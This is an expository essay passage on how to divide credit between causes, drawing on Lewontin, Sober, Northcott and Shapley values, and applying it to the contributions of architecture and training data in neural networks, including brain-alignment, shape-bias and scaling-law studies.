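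Sober thought that it makes no sense to ask how much genes and environment each contributed to a plant's height. He imagined a world where the question would make sense, because genes and environment each supply the plant with "height particles" that we could count and compare. From cases like this he concluded that we can ask how much each cause contributed only if the causes are commensurable in the way they produce the effect, meaning that their contributions can be measured on a common scale. This condition holds for the two bricklayers but not for the bricklayer and the mortar-mixer.

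Trained networks don't seem to have a common unit for measuring the contributions of architecture and data. A classifier's ability to recognize shapes, for example, isn't made up of countable pieces, some supplied by the connections between layers and others by the training photographs. The closest thing to a common unit may be in some simple Bayesian learners, where the prior can be counted as a number of extra examples.

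In *Comparing apples with oranges* (2005), the philosopher Robert Northcott argues that causes can be compared without a common unit. He describes a small dog on a windy heath. Its owner calls, and the dog starts to come back just as a huge gust blows it towards him. The call and the gust have no common unit, since one works through the dog's brain and the other pushes its body. We can still compare how far the dog would have moved with only the call and with only the wind.

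He also argues that a common currency isn't enough. Suppose two lightning bolts, one larger than the other, strike a pool of chemicals. Neither has enough energy to start a reaction, but together they do. We can measure both bolts in the same units, but Northcott gives them equal credit because the reaction needed both. He says the effects must be *separable*, which requires that at least one of the causes could produce some of the effect without the other.

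The dog is a convincing counterexample if the question is what difference each cause made. The lightning is less convincing, because someone asking what each bolt contributed could reply that the larger one supplied more of the energy. But separability doesn't guarantee a unique division either. In the invented table, starting from B on diet 1, each change has an effect on its own. The new architecture lowers the score by 10 points and the new diet raises it by 10, but together they raise it by 50. The particle's motion is easy to divide because the effects of the two forces add up, and the dog's is too if the effects of the call and the wind add up. So dividing a result into shares depends on Lewontin's additivity, whether or not the causes have a common currency.

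### Strength against a baseline

Northcott offers a replacement for variance shares in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006). Leaving out some technicalities, he defines the strength of a cause C as

E(C₁ & W) − E(C₀ & W)

E is the size of the effect, C₁ is the actual level of the cause, and C₀ is a *baseline*, the alternative we compare it with. W is the background, made up of all the other causes, and should stay the same in both terms, as in a controlled experiment. For the invented networks, using A in place of B has a strength of −10 on diet 1 and +40 on diet 2. Using diet 2 in place of diet 1 has a strength of +60 with architecture A and +10 with architecture B.

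The definition explains why "genes or environment?" can seem a meaningless question about one plant. People who find it meaningless are probably using a baseline of no genes or no environment at all. Either baseline gives no plant, so genes and environment each get credit for the full height of a 145 cm plant. With realistic baselines, the two effects differ. In Northcott's made-up figures, an expensive fertiliser adds 45 cm compared with the average of two alternatives, while an expensive strain of corn adds only 7.5 cm.

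An engineer can measure the effect of training data by comparing a trained network with an untrained one, which still produces answers, though they are more or less random. The effect of architecture can't be measured against a similar baseline, because data without a network produces no answers to score.

Northcott's strengths are better than variance shares for deciding what to do. He imagines a farmer who has an old greenhouse and an old strain of plant and can afford to replace only one.

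| Yield per plant | Old greenhouse | New greenhouse |
|---|---|---|
| Old strain | 4 | 6 |
| New strain | 8 | 2 |

She should buy the new strain, which would raise her yield from 4 to 8. But each strain averages 5 across the two greenhouses, so the analysis of variance gives the strain a sum of squares of zero and the greenhouse a sum of 4. A farmer who followed those numbers would buy the greenhouse. The very low yield when both are new distorts the averages, though this farmer will never be in that situation. Northcott's example is somewhat unfair to the method, since a full analysis would also report an interaction of 16 out of a total of 20. A careful farmer would then know not to trust the other two numbers, but she still wouldn't know which improvement to buy.

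Northcott argues in *Weighted Explanations in History* (2008) that strength is relative to a baseline in the same way that velocity or a compass bearing is relative, which doesn't make it subjective. Our interests determine the baseline, but once we have fixed the baseline and the background, the facts determine how strong the cause is.

Estimates of AI progress can depend heavily on the baseline. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much computation is saved, compared with older designs, by a series of ever larger transformers that use *mixture of experts*, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. For the same series of models, the saving grows by about 63% a year when the baseline is an LSTM, but stays at a factor of two, which means 0% progress a year, when the baseline is an ordinary transformer. Both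 figures are extrapolated from small experiments and earlier estimates, so the 63% is uncertain. But the rate of progress will depend on the baseline whenever the advantage over one design grows with size and the advantage over another doesn't.

### Which change comes first

Northcott's causal strengths are well defined, but they aren't shares, because they need not add up to the total effect. He illustrates this with the rise of the Nazis, supposing that the probability of a Nazi government was 0.8 given mass unemployment, Hitler's charisma and widespread antisemitism, and that it would have been 0.1 without the unemployment, 0.2 without the charisma and 0.3 without the antisemitism. The strength of each cause is the drop in probability when it is removed, so the three strengths are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. They add up to 1.8, more than twice the original probability of 0.8.

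One way to get shares that add up to the total gain is to change one factor at a time and credit each with the difference it makes at that point. Suppose an engineer moves from architecture B on dataset 1, which scores 30%, to architecture A on dataset 2, which scores 80%. The total gain is 50 points, and each factor's share depends on which one she changes first.

| Method | Credit to architecture | Credit to diet | Total |
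|---|---|---|---|
| Change architecture first | −10 | +60 | +50 |
| Change diet first | +40 | +10 | +50 |
| Average of the two | +15 | +35 | +50 |

The new architecture made performance worse in one order and produced most of the improvement in the other. The starting and final networks are the same in both orders, so the result gives no reason to prefer either.

Northcott discusses this "ordering" worry and replies that a cause can have several strengths, one for each background. On this view, architecture has an effect of −10 points on diet 1 and +40 on diet 2, and neither number is the single correct one. This removes the paradox by giving up on a single division. In *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?* (2008), he similarly argues that we can divide responsibility for one plant's height between breed and fertiliser, but that no single division is canonical.

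The averages in the last row of the table are *Shapley values*, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, who devised them in the 1950s for dividing a group's winnings among its members. A factor's Shapley value is the difference that adding it makes, averaged over every order in which one could introduce the factors. Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. Two of these conditions are that the shares add up to the total and that a factor that never makes a difference gets nothing.

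Researchers have used Shapley values to explain progress in AI. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used them because they couldn't read each factor's importance directly from the coefficients of their nonlinear statistical model. They concluded that better algorithms had been roughly as important as more computation for progress in image classification. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, attributed 60–95% of the gains in language modelling between 2012 and 2023 to scaling and 5–40% to algorithms. Scaling covers both larger networks and larger datasets, so these shares don't separate architecture from data.

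Averaging is only a convention, though a sensible one. In the example, changing the architecture alone has an effect of −10 points and changing the diet alone has an effect of +10. The remaining 50 points appear only when the engineer makes both changes, and the Shapley method gives half of them to each factor. It would be just as accurate to leave them undivided and report −10 for architecture, +10 for diet and +50 for the combination, which attributes the whole net gain to the interaction.

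Gundlach and colleagues used another rule. They improved a small language model by changing its architecture, its optimiser and other parts of the training procedure. Multiplying the separate savings in computation predicted a combined saving of 21.7 times, but the actual saving was 7.9 times. They divided this smaller total among the improvements in proportion to their separate effects, measured on a logarithmic scale. That is reasonable when all the effects are in the same direction. It fails for the invented networks, where the separate effects of −10 and +10 add up to zero, so no rescaling can make them add up to 50.

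Shapley values also depend on how we group the factors. Suppose that a network gains 30 points if it has the right connections, size and training data, but nothing if any of the three is missing. If we treat connections and size as one factor called architecture, architecture and data get 15 points each. If we list them separately, all three factors get 10 points, so architecture's share rises from a half to two-thirds even though the network is the same. This matters in practice because some factors, such as the tokeniser and the objective, fit neither category well.

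### What carries over to machines

Lewontin believed that nobody could measure norms of reaction for complex human traits, because "the same genotype cannot be tested in a variety of environments". With networks, a researcher can train each architecture on every dataset she is interested in, repeat each run with different seeds, and so measure every combination. Several research groups have done this with real architectures and datasets. Another training run can also measure the second term in Northcott's formula, which is what would have happened otherwise and which a historian has to guess.

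Filling in the whole table also removes a kind of confounding that troubles human genetics. Egeland describes a thought experiment in which a society denies education to children with red hair. Those children do badly on tests, so genes for red hair predict low scores, although the cause is discrimination. A survey of released AI models could mislead in a similar way, because developers often train larger networks on more data. If the larger networks do better, we can't tell from the survey alone whether the cause is their size or their data. An experimenter who trains every network on every dataset removes this correlation between size and data.

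Unlike human genetics, however, the study of networks has no natural population to describe. Heritability may be local, but it describes a group of people who exist whether or not anyone studies them. Even in genetics, *Diversity and its causes* points out, it isn't obvious which mix of genotypes and environments the analysis should use: an even one, one that suits the researcher's interests, or the one that history has produced. An experiment on networks normally uses an even mix of whatever architectures and training datasets the researchers picked. The models that people use might serve as a historical population, but it would be a strange one, since it changes every few months and a few companies decide what goes into it.

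The variance shares would also be less useful here than in genetics. Lewontin accepted that, with a finer breakdown of the genetic part, they could help predict how fast selection would change a population. That works because organisms pass their genes to their offspring, and architectures have no equivalent form of inheritance.

Even when every combination can be run, there is no common unit for measuring changes in architecture and changes in data, so we can't say whether replacing an LSTM with a transformer is a bigger change than replacing Wikipedia with children's books. If the diets in an experiment are much more varied than the architectures, diet will tend to get the larger share, as it did before the near copy replaced diet 1. More training runs would make the scores more precise, but the scores would still depend on which diets and architectures were chosen.

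The table also leaves out how the architecture and the training data produced the scores. Tabery (2007), in *Causation in the Nature-Nurture Debate*, traces much of the dispute in biology to two research traditions. Researchers in one use statistics to ask *how much* of the variation each cause is responsible for, and those in the other intervene in development to ask *how* a trait comes about. The second question is often easier to answer about a network than about a child. McCoy and colleagues found part of the mechanism behind the difference between two architectures by squashing the LSTM's memory values, and they didn't need to give architecture or data a percentage.

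## What do experiments find when they vary architecture and data separately?

In vision, the largest controlled comparison found that training data made more difference than architecture. Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, compared 224 models by how well they predicted the brain's responses to pictures. To measure this, researchers show the same pictures to a network and to a person in a brain scanner. For each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue, they find the weighted sum of the network's internal signals that best matches the voxel's response, then test it on pictures they held back.

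Conwell and colleagues compared models that differed in only one respect. Convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, scored about the same as transformers. Models trained on images alone scored about the same as models trained to match images with text. Changing the training images affected scores the most and the most consistently.

The measured effect of the training objective depends on which objectives are compared. In *What Can 5.17 Billion Regression Fits Tell Us About Artificial Models*, Conwell et al. (2021) also found that architecture mattered little, but the training task had clear effects in their sample of 72 models. Models that sorted images into categories, or that learned from unlabelled images, did better than the rest.

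Most such studies use ready-made networks, which tend to differ in several ways at once. For *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025), Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues instead trained eight versions of DINOv3, a vision transformer from Meta that learns from unlabelled images. The scores below are correlations between predicted and actual brain responses, averaged over voxels.

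| What they varied | What they held fixed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Size: 21 million, 86 million, 300 million and 1.1 billion weights | 1.7 billion everyday photographs, same training length | 0.096, 0.101, 0.105, 0.107 |
| Training: none or the full run | A model with 7 billion weights, same photographs | 0.03, 0.09 |
| Images: everyday photographs, satellite images or microscope images of cells | 300 million weights, 10 million images, same training length | Highest for everyday photographs |

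The scores are low partly because they average over many voxels that the model predicts poorly. The best voxel reached 0.45.

Training seems to matter much more than size here, since a fiftyfold increase in weights added only 0.011 to the score. But the two effects are measured from very different baselines, an untrained network for training and a smaller working network for size. The size trend also doesn't extend to the 7-billion-weight model, which scored below the smallest of the others.

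Raugel and colleagues conclude that size, training and image type affect the score both independently and in interaction. Their evidence covers some interactions better than others. Larger models gained most in higher brain regions, but the researchers varied image type at only one model size, so their results don't show whether satellite images would have hurt a small model more than a large one. Size is also only one part of architecture, and all eight models were transformers from the same family.

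Training on satellite or cell images still raised the scores, but by less than training on everyday photographs. Some of the benefit of training therefore doesn't require the kind of images people ordinarily see.

### Texture and shape

The best-known dispute over architecture and data in vision began with pictures such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 of these pictures with style transfer, a technique that redraws one image with the surface appearance of another. They asked people and four convolutional networks to choose among 16 categories, and counted the answers that matched either the shape or the texture:

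shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People scored 95.9%. AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. All four networks date from 2012 to 2015 and were trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

The researchers then kept the ResNet-50 architecture but repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that an object's surface no longer indicated its category. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%.

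They also found out why ordinary ImageNet encourages the use of texture. They modified a ResNet-50 so that it could use only patches nine pixels wide, too small to show the shape of most objects. The correct label was among its top five guesses 70% of the time when it was trained and tested on ordinary photographs, and 10% of the time when it was trained and tested on repainted ones. A network can therefore do well on ImageNet with little information about overall shape.

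People don't learn to see from repainted photographs, so Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for more natural changes to the training images that would have the same effect. They first tested whether the architectures could learn shape at all, using large letters made of small copies of another letter. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one.

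Hermann and colleagues then tested the suspicion, shared by Hubinger's reader, that random cropping reduces shape bias. The usual random crops can cover as little as 8% of a photograph. The researchers compared them with centre crops and measured shape bias on Geirhos's pictures.

| Architecture | Random crops | Centre crops |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1% | 27.9% |
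| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% |
| VGG16 | 11.2% | 15.8% |

Cropping explains only a small part of the gap between ResNet-50 and people. It moved the network's score by 9 points, and the gap was 76 points.

Other changes to the pictures raised the figure further. With random colour changes, blur, noise, and crops that kept at least 64% of the picture, ResNet-50 reached 48.7%. Applying the changes more often raised this to 55.2%, and training three times as long raised it to 62.2%. Meanwhile, its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%, so the network lost some useful information as it came to rely less on texture.

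Hermann and colleagues concluded that the data mattered most and that architecture had a small effect. Yet an analysis of variance on the cropping table attributes 78% of the variation to architecture, 20% to cropping and 2% to their interaction. The two results are compatible because each factor's share of the variance depends on how much the training data differ. The full set of data changes moved ResNet-50 by 43 points, while the four architectures were only 17 points apart under random crops. A researcher who varied only cropping could have concluded from the same networks that architecture was the main cause.

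*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) questions the test itself, because pictures with conflicting cues show which cue a network follows when the two disagree, not how much ordinary recognition depends on each. A network may encode the cat's shape and still answer "elephant". Hermann and colleagues had recovered more information about shape from the networks' later layers than the networks' answers reflected.

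The pictures also have problems. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives examples in which the supposed texture of one object includes pieces of that object's shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) makes the same criticism, and adds that people in the original experiment answered by clicking on icons, which may have biased them towards shape. According to this paper, older convolutional networks relied mainly on local shape, such as parts of an outline, while newer designs such as ConvNeXt and vision transformers behave differently.

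These criticisms weaken the comparison between people and networks more than the comparison between training sets. The two copies of ResNet-50 were tested in the same way, without icons, and one scored 22% and the other 81%. Changing the training photographs therefore had a large effect on whatever the test measures.

### Who gets mistaken for whom

Geirhos and others returned to the subject in 2021, in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) cites that paper as evidence that even the best models of the time made different mistakes from people. The 2026 paper examines the direction of the mistakes. For example, a system might label 20% of distorted bears as dogs but only 5% of distorted dogs as bears.

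Caglar and colleagues used about 83,000 answers that people had given to distorted pictures in 16 categories, along with networks' answers to the same kinds of picture. *Breadth* is the share of the 120 possible pairs of categories in which the two directions differ, and *strength* is the average size of the difference in those pairs. In the bear and dog example, the difference is 0.15.

| | Breadth | Strength |
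|---|---|---|
| People | 0.71 | 0.042 |
| All networks | 0.54 | 0.141 |
| Networks trained on one kind of distortion | 0.50 | 0.030 |
| Networks trained on a mixture of noise | 0.58 | 0.025 |

People showed slight preferences across many pairs, while the networks showed strong preferences in fewer pairs. The networks trained on a single distortion or on mixed noise had even weaker preferences than people, but still in fewer pairs. These differences would not have appeared in a single score for overall asymmetry, on which both groups of networks were statistically indistinguishable from people.

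Newer architectures had the same problem. Caglar and colleagues tested 15 more recent systems, including vision transformers, and every family showed narrower and stronger preferences than people did. They also looked separately at the systems that an earlier benchmark had ranked as most human-like. One of these was CLIP, which learned from hundreds of millions of captioned web images. The group's breadth was 0.50, against 0.92 for people. (Both figures pool several levels of distortion, so they aren't comparable with those in the table.)

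The paper's title attributes the difference to inductive biases, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. People and networks differ in experience as well as structure, and the experiment didn't equalise either. The results do suggest that the architectures and training data tried so far don't reproduce the human pattern, but they don't show whether other training data would.

### Networks that have learned nothing

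If an untrained network with random weights resembles the brain, the resemblance must come from the architecture, the way engineers draw the starting weights, or the method of comparison. Truzzi and Cusack (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of Visual Activity in the Brain*, compared trained and untrained networks with the brain and argued that architecture contributed more to the resemblance than the learned weights did.

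Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner made a stronger case for architecture in 2025, as ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study* describes. They built untrained convolutional networks, transformers and fully connected networks, and greatly increased the number of random features in the last layer of each. As the networks grew wider, the transformers and fully connected networks became slightly better at predicting brain activity, while the convolutional networks improved far more. The best convolutional network came close to a trained AlexNet at predicting activity in early visual areas of the human brain, and reached about 70% of AlexNet's performance in higher visual areas.

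The researchers then disabled parts of the convolutional design to find out which ones mattered. Scrambling the pixels, so that each filter combined scattered points instead of neighbouring ones, made the predictions much worse. So did removing the nonlinear activation functions. Comparing types of architecture alone would not have shown that the predictions depended on these two features.

One objection is that these networks did depend on another sort of data, because the researchers fitted the weighted sums to brain recordings. With enough random features, some weighted sum is likely to match almost anything, which would explain a very wide network's good score. But the fitting doesn't explain why the transformers and fully connected networks did worse with as many features, since the researchers fitted those to brain recordings too.

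The objection is stronger against *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment*, which reports convolutional networks with random weights that match the brain better than trained classifiers do. The researchers found these networks with an evolutionary search that selected architectures for resembling the brain, so brain data shaped the architectures directly, much as training text shaped Teney and colleagues' activation functions.

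Kazemian's and Conwell's groups measured the effect of architecture at different points, which may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) found that convolutional networks had their clearest advantage early in training and when data were scarce. A small vision transformer needed many more training steps to match the brain equally well. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues found in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* that, after training and fitting, nine architectures all predicted responses in a high-level visual area well.

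So architecture appears to matter a lot before training and less afterwards. Because of this interaction, the claim that "diet matters more than architecture" holds for well-trained models but not for untrained ones. An untrained transformer's low score also doesn't show how well it would score after training on enough photographs.

### Results that change with the measure

In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026), Nils Leutenegger reported that untrained networks matched V1, the first visual area of the cortex, more closely than trained ones did. Seven months later he traced the result to a choice in the analysis.

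Leutenegger had used *representational similarity analysis*, which measures how differently the network responds to each pair of pictures, does the same for the brain, and correlates the two lists of differences. The untrained network led by 0.030 on this measure. But each voxel has a typical level of response, whatever the picture. If that shared pattern stays in the data, the comparison largely reflects how strongly each picture activates V1 as a whole, which depends on the picture's contrast.

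In *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, Leutenegger (2026) found that the untrained network's lead shrank to 0.005 when he removed the scanning session's average pattern. In a second dataset, with eight people, the untrained network led by 0.116 when he left the average pattern in, as he had predicted. With that dataset's standard processing, none of 28 analyses favoured the untrained network.

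The trained network came out ahead in both datasets when each voxel was predicted directly, as in Conwell and Raugel. In the first dataset, though, each picture's average brightness and local contrast alone predicted V1 better than any of the networks, scoring 0.081 against 0.064 for the best network. V1 may be a poor place to look for the effects of learning about objects. Leutenegger's networks were also small, so the result doesn't refute Kazemian's claims about very wide ones.

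The effect of model size can also depend on the measure used. Raugel and colleagues tested whether a model's early layers best match early visual areas and its late layers best match later ones, and found that this correspondence improved in larger versions of DINOv3. *Brain Decodes Deep Nets* (2024) found that many other models tended to lose this correspondence when both their size and training data increased, although CLIP improved. The two studies used different models and methods, so neither trend can safely be generalized across architectures.

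### Same architecture, same diet, different network

Two networks with the same architecture and training data can still differ because of the random seed, as some of McCoy and colleagues' question-forming networks did. In vision, the seed's effect on brain scores can be small, but many of the differences researchers want to explain are also small.

Leutenegger trained five copies of each network with different seeds. In the main test on V1, the trained network did better with all five. In a further check on one person's data, the average difference was only 0.004, and two of the five seeds gave the opposite result. Training only one pair of networks could therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about which was better.

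This makes some of Raugel and colleagues' comparisons less certain. They list one model for each configuration, and the largest two in the size series differ by only 0.002. Their statistical tests account for differences between people but not between training runs. The overall rise across four sizes is more convincing than any one step, but more seeds would help.

### Do architectures converge given enough data?

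If different architectures learn the same representations once they have enough data, the choice between them would matter mostly for cost. The best-known version of this idea is the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which Minyoung Huh and others proposed in 2024. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (Mahner, Roth and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the hypothesis that models' representations become more alike with scale, even when one model works with images and another with text.

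*Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) gives good evidence that vision networks with different architectures, tasks and training data share some dimensions, which are patterns of activity that vary from picture to picture. Chen and Bonner examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions and found that the ones common across the networks were also the ones that best matched the human brain.

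Mahner and colleagues examined what the shared dimensions represent. They used 22,248 pictures of objects to describe each of 162 models, most from Conwell's set, by 50 dimensions. They then scored each dimension's universality by how closely it matched a counterpart in every other model. The scores are corrected for chance, so a score near 0 means no more agreement than chance and a score near 1 means the dimension recurs in all the models. The most widely shared dimensions tended to group pictures by kind of object, such as animals or food.

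But the highest score was only 0.54, and dimensions specific to one model affected which objects it represented as similar about as much as the shared dimensions did. Universality had almost no correlation with the number of weights (0.08) or with ImageNet accuracy (−0.04). If bigger and better models were all approaching the same representation, we would expect both correlations to be clearly positive.

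Architecture had no statistically significant effect on universality, but the confidence interval for the share of variation it explained ran from roughly zero to 29%, so the effect could still be substantial. To test the effect of training data, Mahner and colleagues compared seven CLIP models with the same architecture and objective, and found them unusually similar. However, all seven had learned from large collections of captioned web images, so their training data may not have differed much in the ways that matter. Among 23 ResNet-50 networks trained on the same images, the training task explained an estimated 60% of the variation.

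These findings also make Conwell's result harder to interpret. Chen and Bonner found that reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain. If brain scores depend mainly on what all networks have in common, convolutional networks and transformers could get similar scores while differing in many other ways. Conwell and colleagues themselves worried that the standard methods may be too flexible, because many of their models scored similarly well despite clear differences in their representations.

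The convergence claim is therefore plausible for broad object categories but doubtful as a general rule. Even where networks do converge, the reason may be their similar training data, since nearly all of them learned from photographs that people took of things people care about. More data can also settle only the questions it contains evidence about, as McCoy and colleagues' ambiguous sentences showed. If every cat in the training photographs has both a cat's shape and a cat's fur, a billion more such photographs might not make two architectures agree on how to classify a cat with an elephant's skin.

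## Can built-in knowledge replace experience, and experience replace built-in knowledge?

Untrained convolutional networks predicted brain activity better than untrained transformers, but training removed most of the difference. Experience can apparently make up for some of the built-in structure a learner lacks. In one simple case, built-in knowledge and experience are exactly interchangeable.

A learner wants to know how often a coin lands heads. Call the true rate θ. A common prior for this problem is the *Beta distribution*, written Beta(a, b), which gives each possible θ a probability density proportional to

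θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1)

Beta(1, 1) treats every rate of heads θ as equally likely, while Beta(8, 2) favours coins that usually land heads. When the learner sees h heads and t tails, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of those tosses, θ^h × (1 − θ)^t. The result is Beta(a + h, b + t), so the learner only has to add the new tosses to its counts, a and b. A learner with counts a and b expects heads on the next toss with probability a/(a + b).

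Suppose a designer builds one learner with a Beta(8, 2) prior and shows it no coin tosses. She builds another with a Beta(1, 1) prior and shows it seven heads and one tail, which updates it to Beta(1 + 7, 1 + 1), or Beta(8, 2). Both now give heads a probability of 80%. If three tails follow, both move to Beta(8, 5) and give heads a probability of 8/13, about 62%. They will agree after any other tosses too, because they add the same counts to the same numbers. We therefore can't tell from their predictions which one started with Beta(8, 2) and which one learned it. A third learner, built with a Beta(2, 2) prior and shown six heads, would also make the same predictions.

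The designer could tell the two learners apart by rebuilding each one and changing its early experience. If both first saw one head and seven tails, the first design would have Beta(9, 9) and the second Beta(2, 8). An experiment that controls the learners' history can therefore reveal their designs, even though their later behaviour doesn't reveal that history.

Here the prior and the data can be measured in the same unit, as Sober asked. Starting with a Beta(8, 2) prior is exactly equivalent to starting with a flat prior and observing seven heads and one tail.

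Other priors about the same coin cannot be replaced by any number of tosses. Suppose a learner believes that the coin is either fair or two-headed, with equal odds. After ten heads it is 99.9% sure that the coin is two-headed. A single tail rules that out, and the learner then expects heads with probability 1/2. A learner that starts with Beta(1, 1) expects heads with probability 11/12 after the ten heads and 11/13 after the tail. No series of tosses could give this second learner the first one's beliefs, because tosses only add to its two counts.

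Experience can't always correct built-in knowledge either. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the learner that allows only two possibilities will never learn this. It gave a rate of 70% a prior probability of zero, and no amount of evidence can raise a probability from zero.

### What structure is worth in data

Researchers can measure how much more data a neural network needs when it lacks some piece of built-in structure. Li, Zhang and Arora proved such a result in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (2020). In one of their tasks, a network receives a list of d random numbers and must decide whether the squares of the first half add up to more than the squares of the second half. A suitable convolutional network needs a fixed number of examples, however long the list is. A fully connected network, trained in the usual way, needs a number that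 grows at least in proportion to d².

The fully connected network could represent the right answer, since it can imitate any convolutional network, but training makes that answer hard to find. If the network's starting weights come from a bell curve, rotating all the inputs, which mixes each number in the list with the others, doesn't change how well it learns on average. Its training therefore doesn't favour the original arrangement, in which the two halves of the list matter, over any rotated version. The network must find the right one from the data, and specifying a rotation in d dimensions takes d(d − 1)/2 numbers.

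The number of training examples needed to make up for a lack of convolutional structure depends on the input size, even on this one task. For a small colour photograph, 32 pixels by 32, d is 3,072 and d² is over nine million. The proof concerns tasks constructed to expose the gap, and the number for real photographs may be much lower.

Some symmetries are easier to get from data than to build in. An engineer can build in exact mirror symmetry by averaging a classifier's answers to each picture and its reflection. For very wide networks, which behave like kernel regression, adding reflected copies to the training data can also make the symmetry exact. A fully connected network's kernel gives the same value for two pictures as for their reflections. Reflecting the enlarged training set only swaps each picture with its copy, so the set doesn't change. Standard kernel regression has one solution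 for each training set, so the solution doesn't change either. The network therefore gives the same answer to any picture and its reflection, including pictures it has never seen.

In networks of ordinary width the symmetry is only approximate, and some symmetries need many more copies of each picture than others. Reflection needs one extra copy, while covering every possible shift of a 32-by-32 picture, with pixels wrapping round at the edges, needs 1,023. Even those copies wouldn't supply everything built into a convolutional network, which also combines neighbouring pixels before distant ones.

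### What unlimited size would save

For language models, researchers have measured the trade between size and data more carefully than any other. Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained over 400 transformers and fitted a formula to their errors. People often call it the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model in the same paper:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

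L is the average error in predicting the next token, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with unlimited weights and data. The other letters are constants, and the paper's estimates of the exponents were α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Some people argue that a big enough network would learn from as little text as a person does, since larger models need less data to reach a given error. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses the formula to argue that size can't explain why people need less text.

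Start with a model that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation, which is roughly proportional to N × D. At the best balance, making the network 1% larger and the dataset 1% smaller leaves the error unchanged. The larger network reduces the size term, A/N^α, by about α%. The smaller dataset raises the data term, B/D^β, by about β%. These changes cancel when

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size term is therefore β/α = 0.82 times the data term, and together they come to 1.82 times the data term.

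Now let the network grow without limit, so that the size term vanishes. The data term can rise to 1.82 times its old value before the error gets any worse. That allows the dataset to shrink by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β) = 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Patel rounds this to about ten. He estimates that these models learn from thousands to millions of times more data than people do, and concludes that "humans are on a different scaling curve altogether".

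He adds that other constants wouldn't change the nature of the result. The saving would still have a limit, but that limit depends heavily on the exponents. If both were 0.1, it would be 2¹⁰, or about a thousandfold. The limit also depends on the starting point. Developers often train a small network on more text than the formula recommends, because small networks are cheaper to run. If that left the size term three times as large as the data term, unlimited size would cut the data needed by a factor of 4^(1/0.28), about 140.

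The formula also assumes that the effects of size and data add up, so that a larger network reduces the error by the same amount however much text it reads. Lewontin warned against inferring this kind of additivity from a narrow range of cases. The largest networks in the fit had about 16 billion weights, so applying the formula to an infinitely large network is an extrapolation. The fit also treats each token as new text, so it leaves out whatever a model might gain from rereading.

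Patel's argument is still a good reason to doubt that extra weights alone would make a transformer as sample-efficient as a human. But size is only one part of architecture, and a different design could have different constants.

### Installing a bias by training

A designer can also give a network a bias without changing its architecture, by first training it on other data. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) tried to copy a Bayesian model's prior into an LSTM. The Bayesian model learns *formal languages*, which are sets of strings that follow a rule, such as "one or more copies of AB". Its prior favours languages with short definitions.

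They drew a language at random from this prior, trained a copy of the LSTM on some of the language's strings and tested it on others. They then adjusted the original LSTM's starting weights so that a fresh copy would learn that language better. After 25,000 rounds of this, they had an LSTM with the usual architecture and learning procedure but unusual starting weights.

McCoy and Griffiths compared an ordinary LSTM, an LSTM first trained on practice languages, and a Bayesian model on 56 formal languages. The ordinary LSTM needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian model to reach a given score, while the prepared LSTM needed about as few as the Bayesian model. The practice also seems to have given the network roughly the intended bias. When they removed repetition from the rules that generated the practice languages, the resulting network was worse at languages that involve repetition.

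The benefit for English was much smaller. The researchers trained both kinds of LSTM on 8.6 million words that parents had spoken to children, and measured *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The prepared network scored 19.66 and the ordinary one 19.75. The gap was sometimes wider with less text. In an earlier version with the same title, by McCoy and Griffiths (2023), a small network trained on one thirty-second of the text scored 51.2 with preparation and 57.4 without it.

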